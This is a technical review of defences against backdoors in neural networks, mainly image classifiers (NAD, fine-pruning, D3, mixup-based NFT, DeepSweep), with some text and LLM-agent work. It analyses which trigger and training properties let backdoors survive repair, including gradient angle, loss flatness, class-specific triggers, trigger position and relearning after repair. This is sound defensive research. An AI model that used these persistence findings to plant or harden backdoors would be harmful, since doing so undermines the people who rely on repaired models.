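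The strength of the repair probably also matters. When SIG and Refool survived NAD in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the repair had reduced clean accuracy by less than a third of a percentage point. Li and colleagues' repairs reduced it by about two points for the same attacks, and some of Zeng and colleagues' reduced it by over 30. A weaker repair may remove BadNets but leave a more persistent backdoor, while a stronger one removes nearly everything, including much of the network's ability to do its ordinary task. No one has tested this directly across the three studies. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences and likewise found that the defences' effectiveness varied substantially with the experimental setup.

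Comparisons within one study are therefore better evidence about the attacks than comparisons between studies.

### Trigger size and position

The results don't show that larger triggers are harder to remove. BadNets and the Trojan attack both use a patch that covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, yet after fine-tuning, BadNets still succeeded 17.18% of the time and the Trojan attack 71.76%. SIG covers the whole image and was the easiest attack to remove with both fine-tuning and NAD. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Blend and the smooth trigger both covered the whole image, but after NAD the smooth trigger's success rate was four times as high as Blend's.

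Trigger size can't explain the differences between attacks in the tables above, but it may still matter when the rest of the attack stays the same. In Han and colleagues' tests on encoders, a 15 by 15 patch survived distillation better than patches of up to 10 by 10.

Position had a much larger effect in one experiment. Li and colleagues reasoned that NAD might work less well against a trigger in the centre of the image, because the main object is usually there. The trigger would then barely shift the network's attention, leaving less for attention distillation to correct. They placed a black-and-white square in the centre and varied its brightness by multiplying its pixel values by a number from 0.2 to 1.

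| Brightness of trigger | ASR before repair | After fine-tuning | After NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.85% | 7.51% | 4.92% |
| 0.5 | 99.87% | 7.65% | 3.98% |
| 0.8 | 99.97% | 12.65% | 4.08% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 90.77% | 5.83% |

At full brightness, the attack success rate was 90.77% after fine-tuning and 5.83% after NAD, with clean accuracy of about 80% for both. This is NAD's largest advantage over fine-tuning in any of Li and colleagues' tests. They conjecture that fine-tuning on clean images has more trouble overwriting what the network has learned about the centre of the picture. That can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning reduced the success rate to 12.65% when a slightly darker square was in the same place. The jump between the two brightnesses suggests either a sharp threshold or an unusual training run, but the table gives only one result for each brightness, so it can't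 show which.

Li and colleagues call this an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with the defence in mind, but the adaptation is mild because the attacker only moves an ordinary trigger and otherwise trains the network as usual. They did not test an attacker who also trains the poisoned network to keep its attention maps normal, although the GraphNAD researchers tried this against their own defence for graphs. The test used only one small network and one dataset, and its result at full brightness depends on the doubled beta mentioned earlier.

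### Dormant backdoor units

If the units that carry a backdoor stay inactive on clean images, fine-tuning can't correct them, but fine-pruning can find and delete them. In that case, pruning and fine-tuning should each work better on backdoors that resist the other.

Li and colleagues' results partly match this prediction. The Trojan and clean-label backdoors had the highest ASRs after fine-tuning and the lowest after fine-pruning. Zeng and colleagues' results match it better. The smooth trigger was the only one that NAD failed to suppress and the only one that fine-pruning suppressed.

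Zhang and colleagues, however, found four backdoors that survived both fine-pruning and NAD on CIFAR-10. SIG's attack success rate was still 79.08% after fine-pruning and 96.47% after NAD, and Refool's was about 99% after both. The other two were Lira, which learns an almost invisible pattern of noise, and the composite attack, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary features.

Dormancy also does not easily explain a comparison in which Li and colleagues gave the defender the trigger. They stamped it on clean images, kept the correct labels and retrained the poisoned network. The backdoor's units should respond to the trigger, so they should not be dormant during retraining. Retraining reduced the ASR of BadNets to 3.91%, but the clean-label backdoor still had an ASR of 25.23%. NAD reduced the ASR of the same clean-label backdoor to 9.18% without using the trigger. Li and colleagues suggest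 that the BadNets backdoor involves a few units and the clean-label one many more, but they did not count them.

Gu and colleagues observed dormant units directly, but the claim that these units determine which backdoors survive NAD is still a conjecture, because none of these studies measured how dormant each backdoor was and compared that with how well the repair removed it.

### Overlap with useful features

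A backdoor may instead survive because it shares features with the ordinary task. Repair has to preserve those features, so it may preserve the backdoor too. This explanation has the best experimental support, although shared features don't always protect a backdoor. In the fine-pruning experiments described earlier, fine-tuning removed more of the traffic-sign backdoor when the backdoor shared units with the ordinary task.

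What matters is how training on clean images changes the shared features. Suppose $L_b$ is the backdoor loss, which is low when the network gives triggered images the attacker's label. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of this loss, $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on clean images, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\eta$ the learning rate. For one small step of training on clean images,

$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_c)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,g_c\cdot g_b$$

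If the two gradients are perpendicular, the last term is zero and the step doesn't change the backdoor. The step strengthens the backdoor if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees and weakens it if the angle is greater. For example, if both gradients have length 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the backdoor loss falls by 0.073 at 43 degrees, falls by only 0.019 at 79 degrees, and rises by 0.017 at 100 degrees.

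Zhang and colleagues measured this angle, which they call orthogonality, by passing 1,024 clean images and 1,024 triggered ones through each poisoned network. They measured linearity by adding random noise to the input of the part of the network that carries the backdoor, then testing how well a straight-line relationship predicted the change in each layer's output. A linearity score of 1 means a perfect fit. The table lists nine attacks on CIFAR-10, from the largest angle to the smallest.

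| Attack | Angle | Linearity | ASR after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 79° | 0.99 | 0.87% |
| Trojan | 75° | 1.00 | 8.60% |
| Lira | 73° | 1.00 | 100% |
| Blend | 73° | 1.00 | 2.22% |
| SIG | 72° | 0.77 | 96.47% |
| WaNet | 65° | 0.82 | 1.31% |
| Instagram filter | 62° | 0.82 | 2.13% |
| Refool | 61° | 0.88 | 99.01% |
| Composite | 43° | 0.68 | 93.89% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that defences are most vulnerable to attacks with a small angle or low linearity. The two backdoors with the smallest angles did survive, and SIG's low linearity could explain why it survived despite its larger angle. Lira is clearly an exception, because its angle and linearity are almost the same as Blend's, but NAD left all of Lira and almost none of Blend. On traffic signs, though, NAD reduced Lira to 0.02%. WaNet and the Instagram filter are also exceptions, since both score fairly low on both measures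 but almost nothing was left of either backdoor.

The theory also has a problem. Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training on clean images leaves a backdoor unchanged if the gradients are exactly perpendicular. Taken alone, this result implies that BadNets, which has the largest angle, should be among the hardest attacks to remove by clean fine-tuning. They argue instead that a large angle helps the defence because the backdoor and the ordinary task then use more distinct parts of the network, which makes it easier to forget the backdoor and keep the ordinary task. This explanation is plausible for pruning but less clear for NAD, which never identifies the backdoor's part of the network.

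Their controlled experiments are stronger evidence because they keep the trigger the same and change how the backdoor works. In one, the trigger works only on images from a single class, such as cats. The network must then recognise both the trigger and the cat before it outputs "frog", so the backdoor depends on features that the ordinary task also needs. The table shows the ASR after NAD on CIFAR-10.

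| Trigger | Works on every class | Aeroplane to car | Cat to frog | Horse to truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.78% | 11.89% | 43.09% | 11.51% |
| Blend | 0.01% | 22.17% | 33.41% | 5.51% |
| WaNet warp | 4.61% | 10.55% | 13.27% | 8.65% |

The ASR rose in all nine comparisons, and the angles fell from 60–79 degrees to 47–53 degrees. Even a clean network misclassifies some cats as frogs, so ordinary confusion between classes may account for a few points of the ASR, but not for 43%. Within the group, however, the angle predicts little about the ASR. For the patch, for example, the horse-to-truck backdoor had both the smallest angle and the lowest ASR after repair.

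Zhang and colleagues also trained the network to give the attacker's label with less confidence. For the patch, lowering the intended confidence from 100% to 20% reduced the angle from 79 to 66 degrees and raised the ASR after NAD from 1.81% to 17.81%. Blend and WaNet became only slightly harder to remove, and their ASR after NAD stayed at or below 1.53%, so the effect of confidence depends on the trigger.

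### The share of poisoned images

Overlap may also depend on how many images the attacker poisons. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) compared the features inside networks at two poisoning rates. When the attacker poisoned 10% of the training images, triggered and clean images formed separate groups, and retraining only the final classification layer easily removed the backdoor. At 1%, the groups overlapped, and retraining that layer was not enough to remove the backdoor.

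The paper then reports the effect of replacing the final layer's weights with random values. Retraining the whole network from there lowered the ASR by an average of 35.61 percentage points compared with earlier fine-tuning methods. Freezing the new layer and retraining only the layers before it lowered the ASR by 77.70 points, because those layers had to change their features to fit it. This larger drop supports the overlap explanation.

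Zeng and colleagues' NAD results show a similar trend for the Trojan watermark. The ASR after NAD was 0.82% at a poisoning rate of 20%, 6.34% at 5% and 28.6% at 0.5%. But clean accuracy also rose from 56.84% to 80.92% as the poisoning rate fell, so NAD may simply have disrupted the networks less when fewer images were poisoned. Zhang and colleagues found almost no effect when they varied the rate from 1% to 50% for a patch, a blended pattern and a warp. The ASR after NAD never exceeded 4.61% in their tests, so a low poisoning rate does not reliably make a backdoor harder to remove.

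### The number of target classes

For each class, Neural Cleanse estimates a trigger by looking for a small change that makes the model assign images from every other class to that class. It compares these changes across classes and treats an unusually small one as a sign of a backdoor. This works only if the attacker targets a small share of the classes.

Zeng and colleagues tested two attacks that break this assumption. Against the all-to-all attack, Neural Cleanse left an ASR of 82.88%, the related method TABOR found no trigger, and NAD left an ASR of 2.34%. The other attack used seven triggers, each with its own target class. Neural Cleanse found none of them, TABOR left an average ASR of 40.68%, and NAD left 10.93% with a clean accuracy of 77.38%.

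NAD does not search for a target class, so having many of them should not make it fail. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that NAD reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of an all-to-all attack, which has many target classes, from 79% to 9.7%.

NAD left an ASR of 2.34% on the all-to-all backdoor and 11.66% when the same trigger had one target, but this difference doesn't show that multiple targets make a backdoor easier to remove. An all-to-all attack succeeds only if the network recognises the true class and outputs the next one, so anything that damages recognition also lowers the ASR. The two measurements also have different chance levels. After NAD, the all-to-all network misclassified 24.3% of clean images. If it made errors at the same rate on triggered images and spread them evenly over the nine wrong classes, 2.7% of the images would be assigned to the attacker's chosen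 class by chance. The measured 2.34% is therefore about what a network without the backdoor would give.

After NAD, the smooth trigger's ASR was 54.38% when it was the only trigger but 8.38% when it was one of seven, so the smooth pattern is not resistant to NAD in every network. The number of targets may not be the cause, because the training data also changed. Zeng and colleagues combined seven poisoned copies of CIFAR-10 into a set of 350,000 images, with each trigger on about 3% of them. For the other six triggers, the average ASR after NAD was slightly higher in the combined attack than in the separate ones (11.4% against 8.9%).

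This result also weakens the dormancy explanation. Fine-pruning still removed the smooth backdoor from the seven-trigger network, leaving 9.32%, which suggests that the backdoor's units were still fairly inactive on clean images, but NAD now removed it too.

### Distance from the poisoned weights

Wei and colleagues suggest that removal depends on the repair as well as the trigger, because fine-tuning often stops too close to the poisoned network's original weights, in a region where the network performs well on clean images but the backdoor still works.

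To test this, they fine-tuned networks with four different backdoors and drew a straight line through the weights before and after fine-tuning. They extended the line to twice the distance between the two sets of weights and measured the clean-image loss and the backdoor loss along it. Up to the fine-tuned weights, the clean-image loss fell, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. Beyond that point, the backdoor loss rose and the attack success rate dropped sharply with little harm to clean accuracy, so fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

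A short calculation shows why distance could matter. Training on poisoned data should leave the network near a minimum of the backdoor loss, where the gradient $g_b$ is close to zero. The first-order term in the earlier formula then almost disappears, and the curvature of the loss determines what happens next:

$$L_b(\theta_t)-L_b(\theta_0)\approx\frac{t^2}{2}\,d^{\top}Hd$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the poisoned network, $d$ is the change fine-tuning made to its weights, $t$ is the distance along the line ($t=1$ at the fine-tuned weights) and $H$ describes the curvature of the backdoor loss. Doubling $t$ roughly quadruples the increase in backdoor loss. If the loss is nearly flat along $d$, the weights must move further before the backdoor stops working.

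Their defence, D3, pushes the weights of the network's final layer away from their starting values while keeping the loss on clean images low. It reduced Blend's success rate to 0.22%, compared with 96.11% after fine-tuning and 97.69% after NAD. This is good evidence that how far the weights move matters, because D3 uses neither a teacher nor the trigger. Weight movement may also help explain NAD's success in Li and colleagues' tests, where large early updates disrupted the student before it recovered. This is an inference, since they did not measure that movement.

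Wei and colleagues also tested the role of curvature by training backdoors to sit in flatter regions of the loss. After fine-tuning, the ordinary BadNets backdoor had an ASR of 1.48%, while the flatter versions had ASRs between 26.30% and 71.24%, with the highest for the flattest. Flattening made little difference to WaNet and made Blend less persistent. Flatness can therefore protect a backdoor, but it doesn't fully explain the difference between attacks.

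### Can a defender predict what will survive?

Recent work on language models focuses on properties of the poisoned model rather than the trigger's appearance. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) uses the same first-order approximation as above and finds that whether a backdoor survives ordinary fine-tuning depends on its initial strength and on how training on clean data affects it. Trigger type alone is a much weaker predictor of survival. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a defender tried to displace an unknown backdoor by training the model on a second, harmless one. Across 100 pairs of backdoors, the original disappeared in about 56% of cases and survived at least partly in the rest. Neither the type of trigger nor the share of weights trained reliably predicted the outcome.

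The defender can't use any of this as a test, because measuring the backdoor's strength, its gradient or the curvature of its loss requires triggered images, which the defender doesn't have.

A backdoor may also survive repair even when the ASR is low. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) took image models that had low ASRs after three recent repairs, not including NAD, and fine-tuned them for a few epochs on data that included a small number of poisoned images. The ASR rose above 80% in most cases, while clean models given the same training resisted the backdoor. The repaired models had evidently kept some of what they had learned about the trigger. Zhu and colleagues argue that complete removal requires training that closely matches the backdoor task without disturbing the ordinary one. NAD trains only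 on clean images, so it has no direct way to meet that condition, and a model with a low ASR after NAD could still have a backdoor that a little more poisoned data would restore.

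## How data augmentation changes the result

The random crops, flips and masked squares in NAD's recipe may weaken the backdoor, and they may protect clean accuracy by limiting overfitting to the small clean set. They may also do harm, because the network learns wrong answers if a change alters what an image means but leaves its label alone.

Zeng and colleagues concluded from their tests that NAD is particularly sensitive to the attack and the augmentation. It is hard to tell which effect is responsible, because most experiments change the augmentation along with several other settings. Augmentation during repair can only change how the network responds to ordinary images, because the clean set contains no triggers to crop out or blur.

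### Cutout and mixup without a teacher

Li and colleagues fine-tuned their six poisoned networks without a teacher, with cutout alone and with mixup alone. Cutout masked one 3 by 3 square in each image. The table compares the results with their ordinary fine-tuning baseline, in the first column. The figures are ASRs except in the last row.

| Attack | Crop, flip and 9 by 9 cutout | 3 by 3 cutout | Mixup |
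|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.18% | 28.17% | 68.22% |
| Trojan | 71.76% | 50.22% | 96.20% |
| Blend | 36.60% | 15.30% | 99.11% |
| Clean-label with adversarial noise | 75.08% | 73.33% | 93.77% |
| SIG | 9.18% | 99.95% | 52.11% |
| Refool | 14.38% | 91.86% | 8.76% |
| Average ASR | 37.36% | 59.80% | 69.69% |
| Average clean accuracy | 80.61% | 81.46% | 77.92% |

None of the three came close to NAD's average ASR of 7.22%, so the teacher contributes something that these augmentations do not. Cutout and mixup also failed on different attacks. Cutout left SIG and Refool nearly intact, the two backdoors that mixup weakened most. Mixup had almost no effect on Blend, where cutout did best. Mixup also reduced accuracy more. Its largest loss, over nine points, was on the Trojan network. Ten epochs on 2,500 images may be too little training for a network to adjust to mixup's blended images.

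The mixup result for Refool may be an error. Its ASR of 8.76% matches the one Li and colleagues report for mode connectivity repair against the same attack, and the two clean accuracies, 77.84% and 78.84%, differ by exactly one percentage point. Without that result, mixup's lowest ASR would be 52.11%.

The comparison also has no run without augmentation, so we can't tell how much of each reduction comes from cutout or mixup and how much from fine-tuning itself. It is also unclear how the first two columns differ. Li and colleagues say the other settings matched their main experiments, which would include crop and flip. But they also say they were measuring the independent effect of each method, which suggests they turned crop and flip off.

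If crop and flip stayed on, enlarging the square cut the ASR by 91 points for SIG and 77 for Refool, but raised it by more than 20 for Trojan and Blend. If they were off, crop and flip could explain the differences instead. An example run that accompanies the released NAD code used crop and flip but no cutout. In that run, fine-tuning left BadNets at 18.13%, almost the same as the 17.18% with the 9 by 9 square. NAD left BadNets at 3.57% without cutout and 4.77% with the square. So the larger square seems to make little difference against BadNets, although the same may not hold for SIG or Refool.

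### Does augmentation work by imitating the trigger?

Li and colleagues conclude that augmentation weakens a backdoor only when the altered images resemble the trigger. This makes sense in principle, because a network trained on many correctly labelled images with a mark like the trigger learns that the mark doesn't predict the attacker's label. *I Know Your Triggers* applies this idea to text. Existing attacks with invisible triggers rely on a small set of publicly documented patterns, so the defender can add those patterns to training examples and keep the true labels.

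Data augmentation that resembles the trigger isn't always enough to remove a backdoor. Even retraining with the real trigger on correctly labelled images left the clean-label attack with a 25.23% success rate.

It also fits the cutout and mixup results poorly. The 3 by 3 cutout is the same size as the BadNets, Trojan and clean-label triggers, yet these backdoors kept ASRs of 28% to 73%. Cutout did best against Blend, whose trigger is random noise spread over the whole image and looks nothing like a masked square. Mixup overlays one picture on another, much as the Blend attack does, but left Blend's ASR at 99.11%. This may be because mixup overlays photographs, which are the source of Refool's reflections, while this Blend trigger was noise. That would explain mixup's results but not cutout's success against Blend.

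For BadNets, Li and colleagues suggest more specifically that the black border added by random crop may act like the trigger, which would help to explain why ordinary fine-tuning did fairly well. The geometry gives this some support. With a border four pixels wide, a 32 by 32 crop has nine possible vertical positions and nine horizontal ones, or 81 in all. The trigger goes in the bottom right 3 by 3 corner, which is completely black if the black strip along the bottom is at least three pixels deep or the one on the right is at least three pixels wide. Each happens in two of the nine positions in its direction, so the corner is black in 18 + 18 − 4 = 32 of the 81 positions. The network is therefore trained on a correctly labelled image with an artificial mark in that corner about 40% of the time.

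But the BadNets trigger in these experiments was a grey and white checkerboard with no black in it. The clean-label attack put a 3 by 3 grid in the same corner, and fine-tuning with the same black borders left its attack success rate (ASR) at 75.08%. The two backdoors that fine-tuning removed best, SIG and Refool, had triggers that covered the whole image. Black padding may still help against BadNets, which would be easy to test by filling the border with mirrored pixels from the image and keeping the same random shifts. If the ASR then rose, that would show that the black edges help remove the backdoor.

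Augmentation might also weaken a backdoor even if it doesn't resemble the trigger. Altered images are harder to classify, so they should produce larger weight updates than unaltered ones. That would move the weights further from their poisoned values, and Wei and colleagues' results suggest that this distance matters. None of these experiments measured how far the weights moved with and without augmentation, so this explanation is a guess.

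### Mixup in place of the trigger

*Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) builds a defence on mixup, the augmentation that had the highest average ASR in Li and colleagues' test. The method, Neural Mask Fine-Tuning (NFT), has no teacher. It gives each unit a mask, a number that multiplies the unit's incoming weights and starts at 1. The defender uses blended clean images to train only the masks, leaving the weights fixed. Each layer has a minimum mask value, which is lower in deeper layers, where the researchers expect the backdoor to have more influence. A penalty on moving the masks away from 1 helps to preserve accuracy when clean images are scarce.

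The reason for choosing mixup starts from the repair a defender would make if the trigger were known. If $\delta$ is the trigger, $f$ the network and $\ell$ the classification loss, the ideal repair minimises the loss on triggered images with their correct labels:

$$L_{\text{ideal}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(y_i,f(x_i+\delta)\big)$$

The defender doesn't have $\delta$. Karim and colleagues argue that the mixup loss is, approximately, never smaller than the ideal loss, provided that the trigger is small enough. Reducing the mixup loss should then reduce the ideal loss too. The condition on the trigger's size is:

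$$\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon=R\,c\sqrt{d}\;\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the blending proportion, $d$ is the number of pixel values in an image, and every clean image has length at least $c\sqrt{d}$. $R$ is the smallest cosine of the angle between any clean image and the gradient of the network's output with respect to that image.

The size of the largest trigger the theorem covers depends mostly on $R$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If they are all 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the image's length is about 28, and with evenly drawn proportions $\varepsilon$ is about $14R$. The Trojan watermark in Zeng and colleagues' experiments has a length of 8.7. To cover it, $R$ would have to be at least 0.63. The gradient would then have to lie within about 51 degrees of the image for every clean example, which the theorem does not ensure.

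Even when the condition holds, the bound is loose. The proof covers two classes, and if they are equally common, half of all random pairs mix them. A network can't reach zero loss on a blend with a mixed label, so if the mixing proportions are drawn uniformly, the lowest possible average loss is 0.25. Each triggered image that the network misclassifies adds a loss of at least 0.69, so an average of 0.25 still allows it to get up to 36% of triggered images wrong. The theorem gives a reason to try mixup, but the evidence that it works has to come from the experiments.

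Karim and colleagues tested NFT on CIFAR-10 with several augmentations. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels. AugMix combines several distorted versions of one image. In these tests, RandAugment applied four distortions drawn at random from a list of 14. Adversarial augmentation adds pixel changes computed to raise the network's error. Each table cell gives ASR, then clean accuracy.

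| Augmentation in NFT | BadNets | SIG | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100%, 91.96% | 100%, 88.64% | 100%, 94.11% |
| Mixup | 1.74%, 90.82% | 0.12%, 87.16% | 0.31%, 93.17% |
| Cutout | 5.33%, 87.46% | 5.34%, 85.44% | 100%, 92.68% |
| CutMix | 7.42%, 86.95% | 6.31%, 86.16% | 99.58%, 92.55% |
| AugMix | 6.13%, 87.85% | 5.17%, 86.56% | 100%, 92.66% |
| RandAugment | 35.35%, 61.96% | 4.83%, 82.36% | 58.48%, 80.72% |
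| Adversarial changes | 5.89%, 76.31% | 4.15%, 71.22% | 8.56%, 78.97% |

The repair worked against the Blend attack only with some augmentations. Networks repaired with cutout, CutMix or AugMix kept nearly the whole backdoor, and a defender could not have detected this from clean accuracy, which stayed above 92%.

These results reverse Li and colleagues' for the same pairs of augmentation and attack:

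| Augmentation and attack | ASR, Li and colleagues | ASR, Karim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout against SIG | 99.95% | 5.34% |
| Cutout against Blend | 15.30% | 100% |
| Mixup against SIG | 52.11% | 0.12% |
| Mixup against Blend | 99.11% | 0.31% |

Both teams used the striped SIG trigger and a trigger that blended random noise into the image at a ratio of 0.2. Because the triggers were the same, their resemblance to a masked square can't explain the reversal. The repairs, however, were very different. Li and colleagues trained all the weights on 2,500 images for ten epochs, while Karim and colleagues trained only masks, normally on 500 images for 100 epochs. The effect of an augmentation evidently depends on the repair that uses it, and neither table shows which augmentation a defender should use with NAD.

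Mixup may also contribute less to NFT than the paper's title suggests. Karim and colleagues removed mixup in tests with 10 or 100 clean images against WaNet, LIRA and the input-aware attack. Without it, the ASR rose by about six points and clean accuracy improved. Training the masks therefore removed most of each backdoor even without mixup. But these tests did not include Blend, the attack for which the choice of augmentation mattered most.

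They also added strong augmentation, such as mixup, to two other defences. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) removes units it identifies as carrying the backdoor, and FT-SAM fine-tunes with an optimiser that avoids sharp changes in the loss. The averages below are over WaNet, LIRA, the input-aware attack and ISSBA, another attack whose trigger varies from image to image.

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
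|---|---|---|
| RNP | 9.03% | 89.13% |
| RNP with strong augmentation | 4.66% | 85.19% |
| FT-SAM | 3.69% | 88.92% |
| FT-SAM with strong augmentation | 3.14% | 87.85% |

With RNP, augmentation halved the remaining ASR but lowered accuracy by four points. With FT-SAM, it changed little. Accuracy fell with both methods, so augmentation was not guarding against overfitting in these tests.

### A search over 71 augmentations

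In *DeepSweep*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) searched a library of 71 image transformations for those that work best against known backdoors. They kept six and arranged them into two sets. The defender fine-tunes the network on clean images altered by the first set, then applies the second set to every input the repaired network receives in use.

The second step is a different kind of defence because it can damage the trigger. For example, shifting a picture by two pixels can push most of a 3 by 3 corner patch out of the frame. The trigger may then fail to work even if the backdoor is still in the network. Earlier researchers had tried this step alone, by flipping inputs or shrinking and padding them. Qiu and colleagues note that it defeats simple triggers but not more advanced ones, such as patterns that cover the whole image.

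Combining the two steps greatly reduced the success of eight attacks, including an all-to-all attack and invisible triggers, across CIFAR-10, traffic signs and photographs of faces. It also did better than five earlier defences, among them fine-pruning and input flipping. But these results measure the two steps together, so a low ASR could mean that fine-tuning removed the backdoor or only that the altered inputs no longer activated it. The difference matters to anyone who passes the repaired network on, because the next user may not alter the inputs.

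The search also uses a database of example attacks to decide which transformations to keep. Karim and colleagues object that a real defender rarely knows the trigger. Qiu and colleagues themselves doubt that any one defence can cover every possible trigger, and aim to find defences quickly for known categories of attack. Their results show that a suitable augmentation exists for many attacks, but not that a defender could choose the right one without knowing the attack.

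### Augmented text and clean accuracy

The clearest evidence that augmentation protects accuracy comes from 2024 experiments on text classifiers. Researchers fine-tuned poisoned classifiers on clean examples, first without augmentation and then with one to four augmentation methods combined. The attack was a text version of BadNets, which inserts a rare word as the trigger. SST-2 contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, OLID contains posts labelled offensive or not, and AG News contains news stories on four topics. Each cell again gives ASR, then clean accuracy.

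| Training | SST-2 | OLID | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 100%, 91.6% | 100%, 80.7% | 100%, 94.2% |
| Fine-tuning, no augmentation | 16.5%, 62.5% | 18.3%, 61.3% | 19.2%, 60.8% |
| One method | 16.8%, 63.0% | 17.8%, 63.1% | 18.8%, 65.5% |
| Two methods | 15.5%, 66.6% | 16.8%, 67.9% | 18.3%, 68.6% |
| Three methods | 14.6%, 73.5% | 16.1%, 71.2% | 17.4%, 72.7% |
| Four methods | 13.9%, 81.6% | 15.0%, 80.6% | 16.9%, 78.8% |

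Fine-tuning without augmentation removed most of the backdoor's effect but lowered accuracy by 19 to 33 points. Adding four augmentation methods together recovered 18 to 19 of those points on each dataset and lowered the attack success rate by only a further 2 to 3 points. This restored nearly all the lost accuracy on OLID, but the AG News classifier remained about 15 points below its starting accuracy.

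The small fall in ASR is weak evidence about the backdoor, because ordinary errors can also raise ASR. SST-2 has only two classes, so any negative review that the classifier mistakes for a positive one can count as a successful attack. With all four augmentation methods, the classifier mislabeled 18.4% of clean reviews, and such errors alone could produce its ASR of 13.9%. On AG News, errors spread evenly over the three wrong topics would give an ASR of about 13% without augmentation and 7% with all four methods. The measured ASRs were 19.2% and 16.9%, so the excess over ordinary errors grew from about 6 points to 10. Augmentation made these classifiers much more accurate, but there is no good evidence that it removed more of the backdoor.

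The test also adds the augmentation methods in only one order, so the jump from three methods to four could come from the number of methods or from the fourth method alone. On SST-2, adding the fourth method raised accuracy by eight points, while adding the first raised it by half a point.

The gain from augmentation probably depends on how badly fine-tuning overfits. Li (2022) studied ordinary distillation, with no backdoors, in *What Role Does Data Augmentation Play in Knowledge Distillation* and found that augmentation helps when examples are few and that the student does best when the share of augmented examples stays within a suitable range. The text classifiers had a great deal of lost accuracy to regain, whereas Li and colleagues' image networks lost only about three points in fine-tuning, which leaves little room for augmentation to help.

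Text augmentation has to preserve meaning, which is harder than preserving the content of a photograph. For language generation, Karim and colleagues deleted random words or had another model paraphrase the input. In their machine translation test, every repair cut the attack success score from 99.2 to 8.5 or less, and translation quality on clean sentences fell by less than one point from 27.0. Deleting words is riskier for a sentiment classifier, because removing "not" turns "not good" into "good". *BDEKD* combines augmented text with distillation from several repaired teachers.

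### Flipped traffic signs

The worst failure that researchers have blamed on augmentation is NAD's on German traffic signs, in tests by Zeng and colleagues. They used the image processing from NAD's released code, 5,000 clean images, and the same small VGG network as in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

| Attack | Signs: accuracy after NAD | Signs: points lost | CIFAR-10: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
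| BadNets | 15.19% | 82.5 | 6.2 |
| Blend | 47.71% | 49.7 | 7.3 |
| Invisible, few pixels | 17.41% | 80.3 | 20.3 |
| Invisible, small total change | 15.50% | 82.1 | 42.1 |
| Smooth | 10.06% | 87.8 | 8.1 |
| Trojan square | 23.31% | 74.8 | 32.9 |
| Trojan watermark | 11.16% | 86.7 | 28.1 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 25.53% | 71.6 | 10.7 |

The networks had started at 97% to 98%. Their ASRs after NAD were all below 19%, which means little at such low accuracy.

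Zeng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the preprocessing and give random flipping as their example, because it changes what a sign means. Flipping a picture of a frog leaves its label correct, but flipping a "turn left" sign makes it a "turn right" sign. If the training code flips each image half the time and keeps its label, half the pictures labelled "turn left" show an arrow to the right, and half of those labelled "turn right" show an arrow to the left. If the two classes are the same size, an arrow in either direction is then equally likely to have either label. The network can do no better than give each label a probability of 50%, so it gets about half of these images wrong and its loss on them can't fall below 0.69. If one class is larger, the network learns to prefer it and misclassifies the smaller one.

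Flipping the images would certainly lower accuracy, but not nearly enough to explain a drop to 10% or 15%. Only eight of the dataset's 43 classes form mirror-image pairs: turn left and right, keep left and right, bends to the left and right, and "straight or left" with "straight or right". A flipped "no entry" sign looks the same. A flipped "30" looks odd, but it doesn't resemble any other class, so its label creates no conflict. If all classes were equally common, the mirror pairs would hold 19% of the images, and guessing between the two signs in each pair would lower accuracy by about 9 points. A network that misclassified every sign in those eight classes could still score about 80%, so the network that ended at 10% or 15% must have misclassified most of the other signs too.

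Other results count against flipping as the main cause. In Zeng and colleagues' own tests, NAD lost 42 points on CIFAR-10 against one attack and 33 against another, and flipping doesn't change the meaning of those images. Li and colleagues tested NAD on traffic signs with the Refool attack, and clean accuracy fell by only 1.65 points, from 82.38% to 80.73%. They describe one set of augmentations for all their experiments, which includes horizontal flip.

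That second comparison has a weakness, because Li and colleagues' network started about 15 points below the VGG. If they had also flipped the sign images when they first trained it, it would already have confused left with right, and flipping them again during repair would have lowered its accuracy only a little more. Their released code doesn't show whether they did, because its documentation lists crop and flip for CIFAR-10 and gives no separate settings for traffic signs.

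The learning rate is a more likely cause. The original recipe starts at 0.1, and Zeng and colleagues say they followed its settings exactly. In the tests described earlier, that rate ruined a ResNet-18 teacher on CIFAR-10. A student trained at the same rate to match a ruined teacher has little chance of recovering. The teacher and student were also trained for 20 epochs each instead of about 10, but the extra epochs would matter little if the learning rate kept falling as in the original schedule.

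Beta could also cause a collapse this large. In the traffic-sign results described earlier, raising it from 2,500 to 7,500 lowered NAD's accuracy against Blend by about 40 points. Li and colleagues give no beta for the smooth or invisible triggers, so a team following their settings has to choose one. The VGG may have added to the problem. NAD normally compares the outputs of residual groups, which the VGG lacks, and a beta that suits one network's attention maps may be too large for another's.

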